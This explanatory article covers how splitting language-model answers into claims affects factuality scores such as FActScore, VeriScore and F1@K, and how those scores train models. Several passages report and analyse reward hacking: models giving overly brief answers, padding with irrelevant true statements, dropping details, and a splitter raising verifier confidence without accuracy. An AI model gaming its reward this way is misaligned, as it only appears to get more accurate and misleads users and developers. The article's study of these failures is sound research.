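# How Splitting Answers into Claims Shapes Factuality Rewards

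## From an answer to a factuality reward

A factuality reward is a number that measures how well evidence supports a language model's text. Training uses this number to push the model towards more accurate writing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently but still make factual errors, usually called hallucinations. When a question has a short answer, the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. A biography or a page of medical advice has no single correct version, so developers split the text into separate statements, check each one against an encyclopedia or a web search, and count how many the evidence supports.

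Each statement on that list is a claim, and the program that produces the list, usually a language model, is the claim extractor. Someone has to decide how much goes into one claim, how much context the claim includes, whether opinions belong on the list, and how to handle a fact that appears twice. These decisions change the score the same answer receives, and a model trained on that score will adapt to them.

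Take an invented answer to a question about an invented chemist:

> Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist. She was born in Uppsala in 1871 and won the Linnaeus Medal in 1902 for her work on glass. She was a scientist. Many consider her the finest chemist of her day.

Suppose the birth year and "for her work on glass" are both false. No evidence could settle the last sentence either way. The rest is true: Lindqvist was Swedish, was a chemist, was a scientist, came from Uppsala, and won the Linnaeus Medal in 1902.

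### Why "right" or "wrong" is not enough

Marked as a whole, the Lindqvist answer is wrong because it contains two errors. An answer that also got her nationality, profession and medal wrong would get the same mark, although it is clearly worse. Marking each sentence separately only partly solves this, because one sentence can mix right and wrong claims. The second sentence gives the right birthplace, the wrong year, the right medal in the right year, and the wrong reason for the medal.

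*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Earlier researchers had dealt with mixed sentences in two ways. Some added a "partly supported" label, which annotators interpret differently. Others required every part of a text to be supported, so a text that was two-thirds right scored zero, the same as one that was nine-tenths wrong.

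The all-or-nothing mark can also make training harder, because if nearly every long answer contains an error, nearly every answer scores zero and the reward barely distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Some developers still use a binary reward, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes one among its baselines, but most work on long answers counts claims.

### Extract, search, label, combine

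Counting claims takes four steps. First, the claim extractor turns the answer into a list of claims. From the second Lindqvist sentence, it might extract "Lindqvist was born in Uppsala" and "Lindqvist was born in 1871", plus one or more claims about the medal. Second, a search component looks for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. Third, the verifier, typically another language model, checks each claim against the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. In this example, it labels the birthplace supported and the birth year unsupported. Finally, a formula combines the labels into one score.

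The label "unsupported" covers much more than false claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had three annotators judge 320 claims against the search results for each claim. The annotators found that the results supported 55 per cent of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3 per cent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 per cent. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single unsupported class. A true claim for which the search finds no evidence therefore counts as much against an answer as an invented one.

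The share of claims counted as supported also depends on where the checker searches. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked biography claims first by web search and then against the person's Wikipedia article. In the longer answers, the share of supported claims was about twenty percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Min and colleagues had already allowed for this dependence by defining a claim as supported or unsupported *by a given source*, without trying to establish whether it is true in any final sense.

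### FActScore and its successors

The current procedure comes from FActScore. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well. They picked 183 people of varying fame and nationality and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and Perplexity AI, which adds a search engine to a language model.

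A program split each biography into sentences and passed them one at a time to InstructGPT, with instructions to break each sentence into short statements of one piece of information each. Min and colleagues call these statements atomic facts, which means the same as "atomic claims". Human annotators then revised the list, and a different group marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. By this count, 42.5 per cent of InstructGPT's claims were supported, compared with 58.3 per cent for ChatGPT and 71.5 per cent for Perplexity AI.

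According to the appendix, the people revising InstructGPT's lists split its claims further in 18 per cent of cases and merged them in 34 per cent. So even for biographies, which are among the easiest material, people often divided the information into claims differently from the model.

Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, and Min and colleagues then automated it. Their automatic version uses InstructGPT's lists of claims without human revision, retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and has a language model judge each claim. The best variant for each system scored within two percentage points of the human score. Automation made it cheap to evaluate thousands of biographies and possible to use the score in training, where paying people to read every answer would cost too much.

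Later work often refers to two successors, SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the approach beyond biographies by rewriting vague claims, checking claims for relevance, and searching Google for evidence. VeriScore, from Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute.

### Precision, detail and F1@K

Write T for the number of claims the extractor lists and S for the number the verifier labels supported. **Factual precision** is the share that has support:

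P = S / T

FActScore is this fraction, averaged over all the requests that a model did not decline to answer. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so "She was a scientist" counts as much as a claim about the Linnaeus Medal. Min and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

When an answer yields no claims, T is zero and the evaluator has to choose a value for P. This choice can greatly affect the measured precision. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, one trained model often replied with a single word. Its precision on a set of general questions was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when they were excluded.

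Precision also doesn't measure how much information an answer contains. Two small open models in the FActScore study, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of around 40 per cent, but Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 claims each and Vicuna's about 46. A model can even raise its precision by leaving out its least confident statements or declining hard requests. Researchers therefore report a second number, the **detail level**, which is S, the count of supported claims.

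**F1@K** folds both concerns into one figure. It needs a target number of supported claims, K, and defines recall as progress towards that target, capped at 1:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either of the two is low. With K set at 20, compare a cautious answer and a fuller one:

| | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
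|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fuller answer | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Precision favours the cautious answer and F1@20 the fuller one, in spite of its ten unsupported claims.

The weak point is K, because ordinary recall would divide by the number of facts a complete answer should contain, and nobody knows that number for an open question. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models under comparison. K therefore changes with the set of models, and Amatya and colleagues saw this move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The effect of K can be far larger. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) reports from the SAFE study, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call the constant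 "semi-arbitrary" and prefer to report precision and detail level side by side. That seems more informative for evaluation, though training still needs a single number.

All of these figures are calculated from S and T, and both come from the claim extractor. Different reasonable extraction choices, covered one at a time below, give the same Lindqvist answer a factual precision anywhere from 0.33 to 0.75, even though the facts about her life don't change.

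### How the score trains a model

A score becomes a training signal in one of two ways, depending on whether the answers exist before training starts.

In offline training, factuality scores can determine which of two answers is preferred. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) worked with biographies of 355 well-known people, 59 of whom they set aside for testing. They sampled ten biographies of each person from a language model and computed the factual precision of each one with FActScore. They then compared all 45 possible pairs for each person, labeling the higher-scoring biography as preferred without human judgment and discarding ties.

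Tian and colleagues then trained on the pairs with DPO, a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that learns directly from such preferences. It makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the original model. DPO uses only the order within a pair, so a biography that wins by 0.01 is treated the same as one that wins by 0.5, unless the developers filter out pairs with close scores. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2, the average biography went from 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims to 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect.

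Online training scores fresh answers as the model produces them. The usual method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, the reward function scores them all, and each answer's score minus the group average becomes its "advantage". Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The average is 0.65, so the advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Training makes the wording of the two better answers more likely and that of the two worse ones less likely. Then the slightly altered model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. (The standard version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, also divides by the spread of scores within the group; Chen and colleagues leave that out.)

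The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to score one answer, which is acceptable for an evaluation but far too slow for a training loop. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

Both kinds of training usually include a penalty or reference term that discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started. This term doesn't correct the direction in which the model drifts.

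### Why small flaws grow under training

A scorer that makes mistakes can still be useful for evaluation if the mistakes average out. Automatic FActScore came close to the human scores for whole systems over many biographies, but Min and colleagues warn that it is "not perfect in individual judgments". Training depends on those individual judgments, because each DPO pair or GRPO group compares only a few answers to one prompt, and a scoring error can reverse which answer the model learns to favor.

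Random errors of this kind mostly slow training down. Systematic ones are worse, because the extractor's quirks tend to depend on phrasing, such as how a sentence joins two facts or whether it repeats an earlier one, and training can change how the model phrases its answers. Some answers in a group will score higher because of a quirk, and training makes answers like them more common in later groups. Raising the reward in this way, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, is known as reward hacking. A quirk that raised every answer's score by the same amount would not cause this, because GRPO subtracts the group average and the order of a DPO pair would not change.

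The general pattern is often summed up as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. At first both the large model's score and the imitation's score rose. Past a certain point, the large model's score fell while the imitation's kept rising. Penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and gave no better result for the same amount of drift. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in offline methods that train directly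 on preferences.

Gao and colleagues studied models trained to imitate a judge, and a reward based on checking claims against Wikipedia may well be harder to exploit. Tian and colleagues tested for the problem by having people check biographies that an earlier Llama model wrote before and after training. Their checks showed accuracy rising from 0.58 to 0.85, almost exactly as much as FActScore did, so most of that gain was real. Online training has produced clearer failures. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

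That model exploited the formula, which anyone can inspect before training starts. The extractor's tendencies are harder to see because they depend on a prompt and on the behaviour of another language model. If the extractor lists "She was a scientist" as a separate claim, for instance, Lindqvist's biography earns credit for a sentence that adds nothing to the first one. In an evaluation, this raises the scores of models that already write such sentences. In training, it makes the model more likely to write them about Lindqvist and every other scientist it is asked about.

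## Choosing how much one claim contains

A claim extractor can split "won the Linnaeus Medal in 1902 for her work on glass" into three atomic claims or keep it as one larger claim. The larger claim keeps its modifiers, meaning the dates, places, reasons and conditions that qualify the main fact. VeriScore, unlike FActScore, keeps modifiers. This choice affects both the score and the verifier's accuracy.

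### The Lindqvist answer, split two ways

The table splits the whole answer both ways, before any filter removes opinions or repeats.

| Larger claim | Supported? | Small claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist | Yes | She was Swedish; she was a chemist | 2 of 2 |
| She was born in Uppsala in 1871 | No | She was born in Uppsala; she was born in 1871 | 1 of 2 |
| She won the Linnaeus Medal in 1902 for her work on glass | No | She won the medal; she won it in 1902; she won it for her work on glass | 2 of 3 |
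| She was a scientist | Yes | She was a scientist | 1 of 1 |
| Many consider her the finest chemist of her day | No | Many consider her the finest chemist of her day | 0 of 1 |
| **Factual precision** | **2/5 = 0.40** | | **6/9 = 0.67** |

The text and its errors are the same in both columns, but the scores differ because two of the statements are partly false. Splitting these into small claims gives credit for their true parts, whereas one wrong year or reason in a larger claim makes the whole claim fail. The 0.67 is roughly the share of the information that is correct, and the 0.40 is the share of the statements that a reader could safely repeat in full.

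Finer splitting can also lower the score. Suppose Lindqvist never won the medal. As one claim, the invented prize counts as one failure and precision stays at 2/5. Splitting only that claim into its three parts produces three failures, since she didn't win the medal, didn't win it in 1902 and didn't win it for her work on glass. Precision falls to 2/7, or 0.29. Coarser splitting can raise the score. An extractor that left all four original sentences whole would give the original answer 2/4, because the wrong year and the wrong reason would be in the same failing claim.

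The effect of claim size on the score depends on the kind of error. Splitting an answer into smaller claims tends to raise its score if it gets details wrong in otherwise true statements, and to lower its score if it invents whole events.

### Twelve models, seven splitting methods

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of the effect in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They repeatedly scored the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models, changing only how they split the biographies into claims.

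Three of their methods used prompts from earlier work: one from FActScore, one from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, and one that told the model to split each sentence "as much as possible". Another used a variant of the FActScore prompt with fewer worked examples. Another gave the language model each sentence and its grammatical analysis. PredPatt, a rule-based program, split sentences along their grammatical structure, and a language model then smoothed the wording.

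The remaining method is Wanner and colleagues' own, and they based it on two ideas from philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that the most basic facts are properties of individual things and relations between them. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, which builds on Donald Davidson's work, treats events as things too, so an event's time, its place and each participant become separate statements about it. Wanner and colleagues split the 21 example sentences from FActScore by hand along these lines. One sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins gave 13 claims, including "Michael Collins was born on the 31st day of a month" and a claim that he was born before he took part in the Apollo 11 mission.

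These are the averages over the 12 models, with FActScore in per cent:

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| "As much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
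| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |

PredPatt accounts for most of the spread in FActScore, and the problem was the accuracy of its claims more than their size. Only 86 per cent of them followed from the sentence they came from. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". Across the other six methods, the number of claims more than doubles, but the average score moves by only 2.3 points. The two effects in the Lindqvist example probably mostly cancel out over 6,000 biographies, but they don't necessarily do so within a single answer, and training compares single answers.

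The ranking of the models was fairly stable too. The FActScore prompt and the Russellian examples put all 12 in the same order. But with PredPatt, GPT-4 dropped from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. PredPatt made more mistakes on GPT-4's sentences. Of the claims it extracted from them, 83 per cent followed from the text, compared with 94 per cent for Alpaca's. The splitter's errors therefore lowered the score of the model that wrote the biography. In training, that could teach a model to write sentences that are easy to split.

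Wanner and colleagues introduced **DecompScore**, the average number of claims per passage that their source sentences support. A language model checks each claim against the sentence it came from instead of Wikipedia, so claims that the splitter made up don't count. Wanner and colleagues prefer the splitting method with the highest score, because splitting finely and covering the whole sentence both raise it.

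Someone building a reward has reason to doubt that preference. DecompScore also rises when the splitter repeats itself or lists trivial claims, and Wanner and colleagues did not test which method's FActScore came closest to human scores. A DecompScore of 42.3 is good evidence that a method splits finely and seldom invents anything, but not that 33.0 is a better estimate of the biographies' accuracy than 35.3.

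#### Examples matter more than the instruction

Wanner and colleagues paired the same worked examples with two different instructions, the FActScore prompt's request for "independent facts" and another prompt's request to split as much as possible. The results were almost the same, with 32.6 and 32.9 claims per biography and identical lists for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Their own prompt had an equally plain instruction and drew on the same example sentences, but with the new hand-made splits, and it produced about a third more claims. The number of examples hardly mattered. A developer who wants smaller or larger claims should therefore start by rewriting the examples.

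Even then, the model only partly follows them. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy, Wanner and colleagues wrote 15 claims by hand. Their prompt produced eight and the WiCE prompt five. No method put the day, month and year of his death in separate claims, although the Russellian examples do this with dates of birth.

#### Why the finest split scored low

The Russellian method tied with WiCE at 33.0, and only PredPatt scored lower. Wanner and colleagues offer an explanation for PredPatt's low score but not for the Russellian method's. Invented claims can't be the main cause, because when they removed every claim that the source sentence did not support, the Russellian score rose to 35.6 and the FActScore prompt's to 38.0, leaving the gap between them about the same.

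A more likely cause is that one error can appear in several claims. According to the Nash sentence, he had a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age and received bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. If only the year were wrong, the Russellian list would score 6/9, or 0.67, because three of its nine claims mention the year. The FActScore prompt also produced nine claims, but only one mentions the year, so its list would score 0.89. The WiCE prompt produced four claims, two of which mention the year, so its list would score 0.50. The score therefore depends on how many claims contain the error as well as on the total number of claims. Some very small claims may also fail because Wikipedia never states anything so basic outright.

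### When splitting makes the verdicts worse

The arithmetic so far assumes that the verifier labels every claim correctly. Evidence is mixed on the usual argument for splitting, which is that small claims are easier to check. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialised fact-checking model of the same name, reports that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked atomic claims instead of whole ones, at two to four times the cost.

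In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied why splitting helps in some studies and hurts in others. They gave verifiers of different strengths the same texts, both whole and split into claims. For the split texts, they combined the claims' scores into one verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50.

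| Text | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, which were already short, FActScore's fine split helped AlignScore, the weakest verifier, a little but lowered MiniCheck's score by almost nine points. Splitting the longer ChatGPT answers into about five claims with VeriScore helped slightly, but splitting them into almost nine with FActScore did not.

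Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Write A(whole) for the verifier's accuracy on the unsplit text and A(parts) for its accuracy on the simpler claims. Let e be the chance that one search brings back misleading evidence, and E the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Then:

gain from splitting = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose E is 0.15 and e is 0.05, which are invented values. A weak verifier that improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on small claims ends up at 0.68 with splitting and 0.57 without it, so splitting helps. A strong verifier that improves only from 0.88 to 0.92 ends up at 0.78 with splitting and 0.84 without it, so splitting hurts. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the problem than for predicting results.

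They did test its main implication, by building texts of one to nine sentences and telling GPT-4o to split each into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence texts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences.

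A factuality reward can still reasonably split a sentence into several claims. Hu and colleagues needed a single verdict on each text, so one wrongly rejected claim could reverse the result. Factual precision averages the verdicts, so one wrong verdict among 20 claims moves the score by only 0.05. But the quality of the splits matters in both settings. When Hu and colleagues had the splitter review its own list for errors and try again, the FActScore result in the last row of the table rose from 57.9 to 67.0. Much of the harm seems to have come from vague, repeated or distorted claims, which are more likely, but not inevitable, when claims are smaller.

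*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verification only when each small claim came with evidence that matched it. Reusing the original statement's evidence brought no reliable gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. A developer who moves to smaller claims but still runs one search per sentence, perhaps to save time during training, may therefore do the extra work of splitting without improving verification.

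Some newer systems vary the size of a claim. *MedSNIP* (2026) sets it by type of text. A consumer health answer listing three side effects of a drug yields three claims, while a sentence describing a chain of causes in a clinical case stays whole. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets the size sentence by sentence. It maps the links a sentence makes between people, places and things. If every item is within three links of every other, the verifier checks the sentence as a unit. Otherwise it checks each link, then runs new searches for any that remain unresolved.

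ElementCheck had the best average result across the five groups of models that Wang and colleagues tested. But it returns one verdict per sentence, and a single refuted link makes the whole sentence fail. As a reward, it would behave like a system with large claims, no matter how finely it checks each sentence.

### Training the splitter to suit the verifier

If verifiers handle some claim sizes better than others, a program could learn the right size for each by trial and error. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) define a claim's **atomicity** as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and one with four has 2. They found that different verifiers were most confident at different levels of atomicity. With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did best on single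 facts. A smaller model trained specifically for verification did best on claims with four.

Their system, DyDecomp, decides whether to leave each claim alone or have a language model split it in two. It is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities the verifier gives to "true" and "false". Lu and colleagues chose confidence because nobody has correct labels for newly created claims. On multi-fact claims, average confidence was 0.07 higher than with the existing prompts, and accuracy on text from Perplexity AI was 0.12 higher.

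On text from ChatGPT, DyDecomp raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. For claims with four facts, checked against retrieved evidence, its confidence was 0.644 and its accuracy 0.652, compared with 0.616 and 0.844 for the FActScore prompt. Lu and colleagues recognise this as over-optimisation and attribute it to the limits of the verifier. It is a small case of reward hacking in the splitter, before any answer-writing model is involved.

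Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried to prevent this with a broader reward. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the splits of a 405-billion-parameter one, then trained it with GRPO. The reward had three equal parts: correct formatting, agreement between the verifier's conclusion and the known label, and a checklist that another model applied to each claim. The checklist included whether the claim kept its necessary qualifiers and added no new information. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported labels, over six test settings.

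| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The gain over the VeriScore prompt is only two points, so training a splitter may not be worth the effort for everyone. The comparison with DyDecomp is also inexact because DyDecomp used a different verifier. The failures are more informative. DyDecomp hardly split anything, and on long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat its pipeline correctly classified 94 per cent of supported answers but only 8 per cent of unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that searching on a long, mostly true passage rarely finds the evidence against its one false part. When they trained their own splitter without the checklist or the imitation stage, it also moved towards fewer, larger claims, and its macro-F1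 on ChatGPT answers fell from 68.6 to 64.9.

These failures matter for the Lindqvist example because its score of 0.40 assumes that the verifier catches every false modifier. If the verifier misses "for her work on glass", the whole medal claim passes and precision rises from 0.40 to 0.60. With small claims, missing the same error raises precision only from 0.67 to 0.78. Larger claims make the score stricter when the verifier is accurate, but each verifier mistake changes precision more.

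### Scoring a fact and its details separately

Small claims can lose the context that a verifier needs, and large claims give no partial credit. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to avoid both problems by separating what the verifier reads from what the formula counts. Their system writes each claim as a core fact, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any modifiers as labelled qualifiers. The medal claim would look something like this:

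(Lindqvist, won, Linnaeus Medal), time: 1902, reason: work on glass

The verifier reads the whole claim at once, which tells it which medal and year to check. If it finds an error, it marks which part is wrong. The core and each qualifier then count as separate units, and the score is the number of supported units divided by the total. The medal claim scores 2/3. If the birth claim has Uppsala in its core and 1871 as a qualifier, and the other claims stay as in the small split, the Lindqvist answer scores 6/9, the same as with the small claims.

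Liu and colleagues ran TriQua with each of five language models and compared its scores with human judgements of 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. The mean error is the average distance from the human score on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems they compared included RefChecker, which uses core facts without qualifiers.

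| Scoring method | Pearson correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 0.079–0.085 |
| TriQua, each claim scored as a whole | 0.88–0.90 | 0.092–0.101 |
| TriQua, repeated units not merged | 0.89–0.90 | 0.082–0.088 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 0.087–0.090 |
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 0.085–0.101 |

Scoring the same claims as wholes, without partial credit, clearly increased the error. Merging repeated units brought a smaller improvement. Units repeat because a qualifier can belong to more than one claim. For example, if a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies, TriQua may attach "played for Corinthians" to each trophy. This produces four units for three pieces of information, and merging reduces the count to three.

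The comparison somewhat favours TriQua, which counts small units, because the human scores are shares of supported atomic claims. An average error of 0.08 is also large for training, where the scores of answers to the same prompt may differ by no more than that. Part of the error may be the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancel out, but Liu and colleagues could not measure this because they scored only one biography per person.

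On a benchmark of shorter claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim whole still beat TriQua, with an F1 of 86.2 against 85.9 for one model and 87.6 against 83.5 for another. In TriQua, a unit fails only if it contains the text that the verifier marked, so if Lindqvist never won the medal and the verifier marks only the core, the invented date and reason still count as supported.

### What each size encourages

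Suppose a model in training is unsure whether Lindqvist won the Linnaeus Medal, and she did not. Writing "Lindqvist won the Linnaeus Medal" scores 0 out of 1. Writing "Lindqvist, a Swedish chemist from Uppsala, won the Linnaeus Medal" scores 3 out of 4 with small claims, because her nationality, profession and birthplace are all true. If the whole sentence counts as one claim, it still scores 0. A reward based on small claims therefore encourages the model to add details it is sure of to a claim it doubts. TriQua has the same weakness because it also gives credit for true details. Merging repeated claims would stop the model from getting credit twice for the same detail, but the model could still add new ones.

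Large claims create the opposite incentive. Adding a correct date to a claim doesn't increase the reward, because the claim counts once with or without it, but a wrong date loses the credit for the whole claim. The model therefore does better by leaving out even a date it is fairly sure of.

Suppose an answer has ten claims, six of them supported, plus an eleventh that is certain to be supported, that Lindqvist came from Uppsala. Its precision is 7/11, or 0.636. The model could also add her birth year, which it has a 70 per cent chance of getting right. As a separate claim, the year raises expected precision slightly, to 7.7/12, or 0.642. As part of the Uppsala claim, it lowers expected precision to 6.7/11, or 0.609. A reward for detail that counts supported claims wouldn't help, because making a claim more specific doesn't raise the count. The simplest way for the model to raise its score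 is to leave out years, figures and conditions.

Both predictions are inferences from the arithmetic. The studies of claim size described here scored existing texts or trained splitters, and none trained a model to write answers under different claim sizes. The nearest evidence for lost detail is in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), where two annotators judged a Mistral model's biographies after factuality training to be "more vague overall" than the baseline's. But that study did not vary claim size, and under many kinds of training a model can avoid errors by being vague. For padding, Chen and colleagues saw a model raise its precision and detail level by adding general, true statements that were less relevant to the question, but these were separate statements rather than modifiers around a doubtful fact.

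## Making each claim understandable on its own

"She won the medal," one of the small claims from the Lindqvist answer, can't be checked as written. A web search for those words would return pages about many women and many medals. The verifier would have to guess who "she" is and might accept the claim because of a page about somebody else. The arithmetic in the last section was based on the assumption that the verifier knew who "she" was.

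A language model usually rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the text around it, for example as "Lindqvist won the Linnaeus Medal". Researchers call this **decontextualization**. The words this adds to the claim can be false, or can earn credit of their own.

### What a rewrite has to preserve

The usual starting point is the definition that Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) gave in *Decontextualization*, although *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the term itself to a paper from 2020. Choi and colleagues start with a sentence s and its context c, meaning the sentences before it. A new sentence s′ is a valid rewrite if it meets two conditions:

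1. A reader can interpret s′ without any context.
2. Read without context, s′ has the same truth-conditional meaning as s has in context c.

A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what would have to be the case for it to be true. It leaves out implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. In one example, someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and someone else replies that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite of the reply must name the team and the competition, but it doesn't have to keep the suggestion that Croatia has never won.

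Choi and colleagues had 28 annotators rewrite sentences from Wikipedia. The annotators replaced pronouns, completed partial names and added phrases that the context implied, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" after a statement that a film won the Palme d'Or. They also deleted connecting words like "therefore", which make little sense without the previous sentence. Of the 11,290 sentences in the training set, 60 per cent needed edits and 31 per cent needed none. The annotators judged the other 9 per cent impossible to rewrite, often because they were part of a story.

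The figures would probably be worse for other kinds of text. Choi and colleagues chose their sentences so that simple edits would work for about 90 per cent of them, and a pilot study had shown that news and fiction were much harder. A model's biographies should be fairly easy to rewrite, but its plot summaries may not be.

The definition also doesn't specify how much context to add. For a sentence about "the competition", one annotator wrote "the American Baking Competition", and another added that it was a reality television series. Both rewrites are valid, but a verifier has to check the extra phrase, which a human reader can ignore. Fact-checking systems also differ in what they clarify. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE concentrates on pronouns and vague references, while VeriScore concentrates on times and places. Claimify, a more recent extractor, also resolves ambiguous wording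 as it splits text into claims.

### Enough context and no more

A claim can be ambiguous even when it includes a person's full name. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the claim stands alone as "Ann Jansson won a medal", a page about a different Ann Jansson can appear to support it.

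Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose two criteria for what they call a molecular fact, or molecular claim:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim has the meaning it had in the answer, and it identifies the people and events without ambiguity.
- **Minimality:** among the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would support.

The second criterion picks the rewrite that the most documents fully support, from among those that meet the first criterion. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does well because most pages about her mention her sport. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF does badly, because a page could confirm the rest of the claim without giving her birthday. Similarly, "Lindqvist, the Swedish chemist" is a better label than "Lindqvist, the chemist born in 1871", even when the year is right.

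Nobody can count every supporting document, so the method approximates the criteria with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first prompt has the model identify the claim's main subject and judge whether several people or things share that name. If so, the model names a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year. The second prompt has it rewrite the claim with that detail, taken from the original answer. The method can miss a namesake absent from the model's training data, which is most likely with obscure people.

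#### How often a rewrite adds too much

Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from excess context on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They rewrote the claims with SAFE's prompt and with a simpler prompt that placed fewer limits on what to add. Where a rewrite contained at least two facts from the answer, they had a language model write an article supporting every fact in the answer except one that the rewrite had added to the claim. If the original claim passed when checked against this article but the rewrite failed, the added fact had caused the failure.

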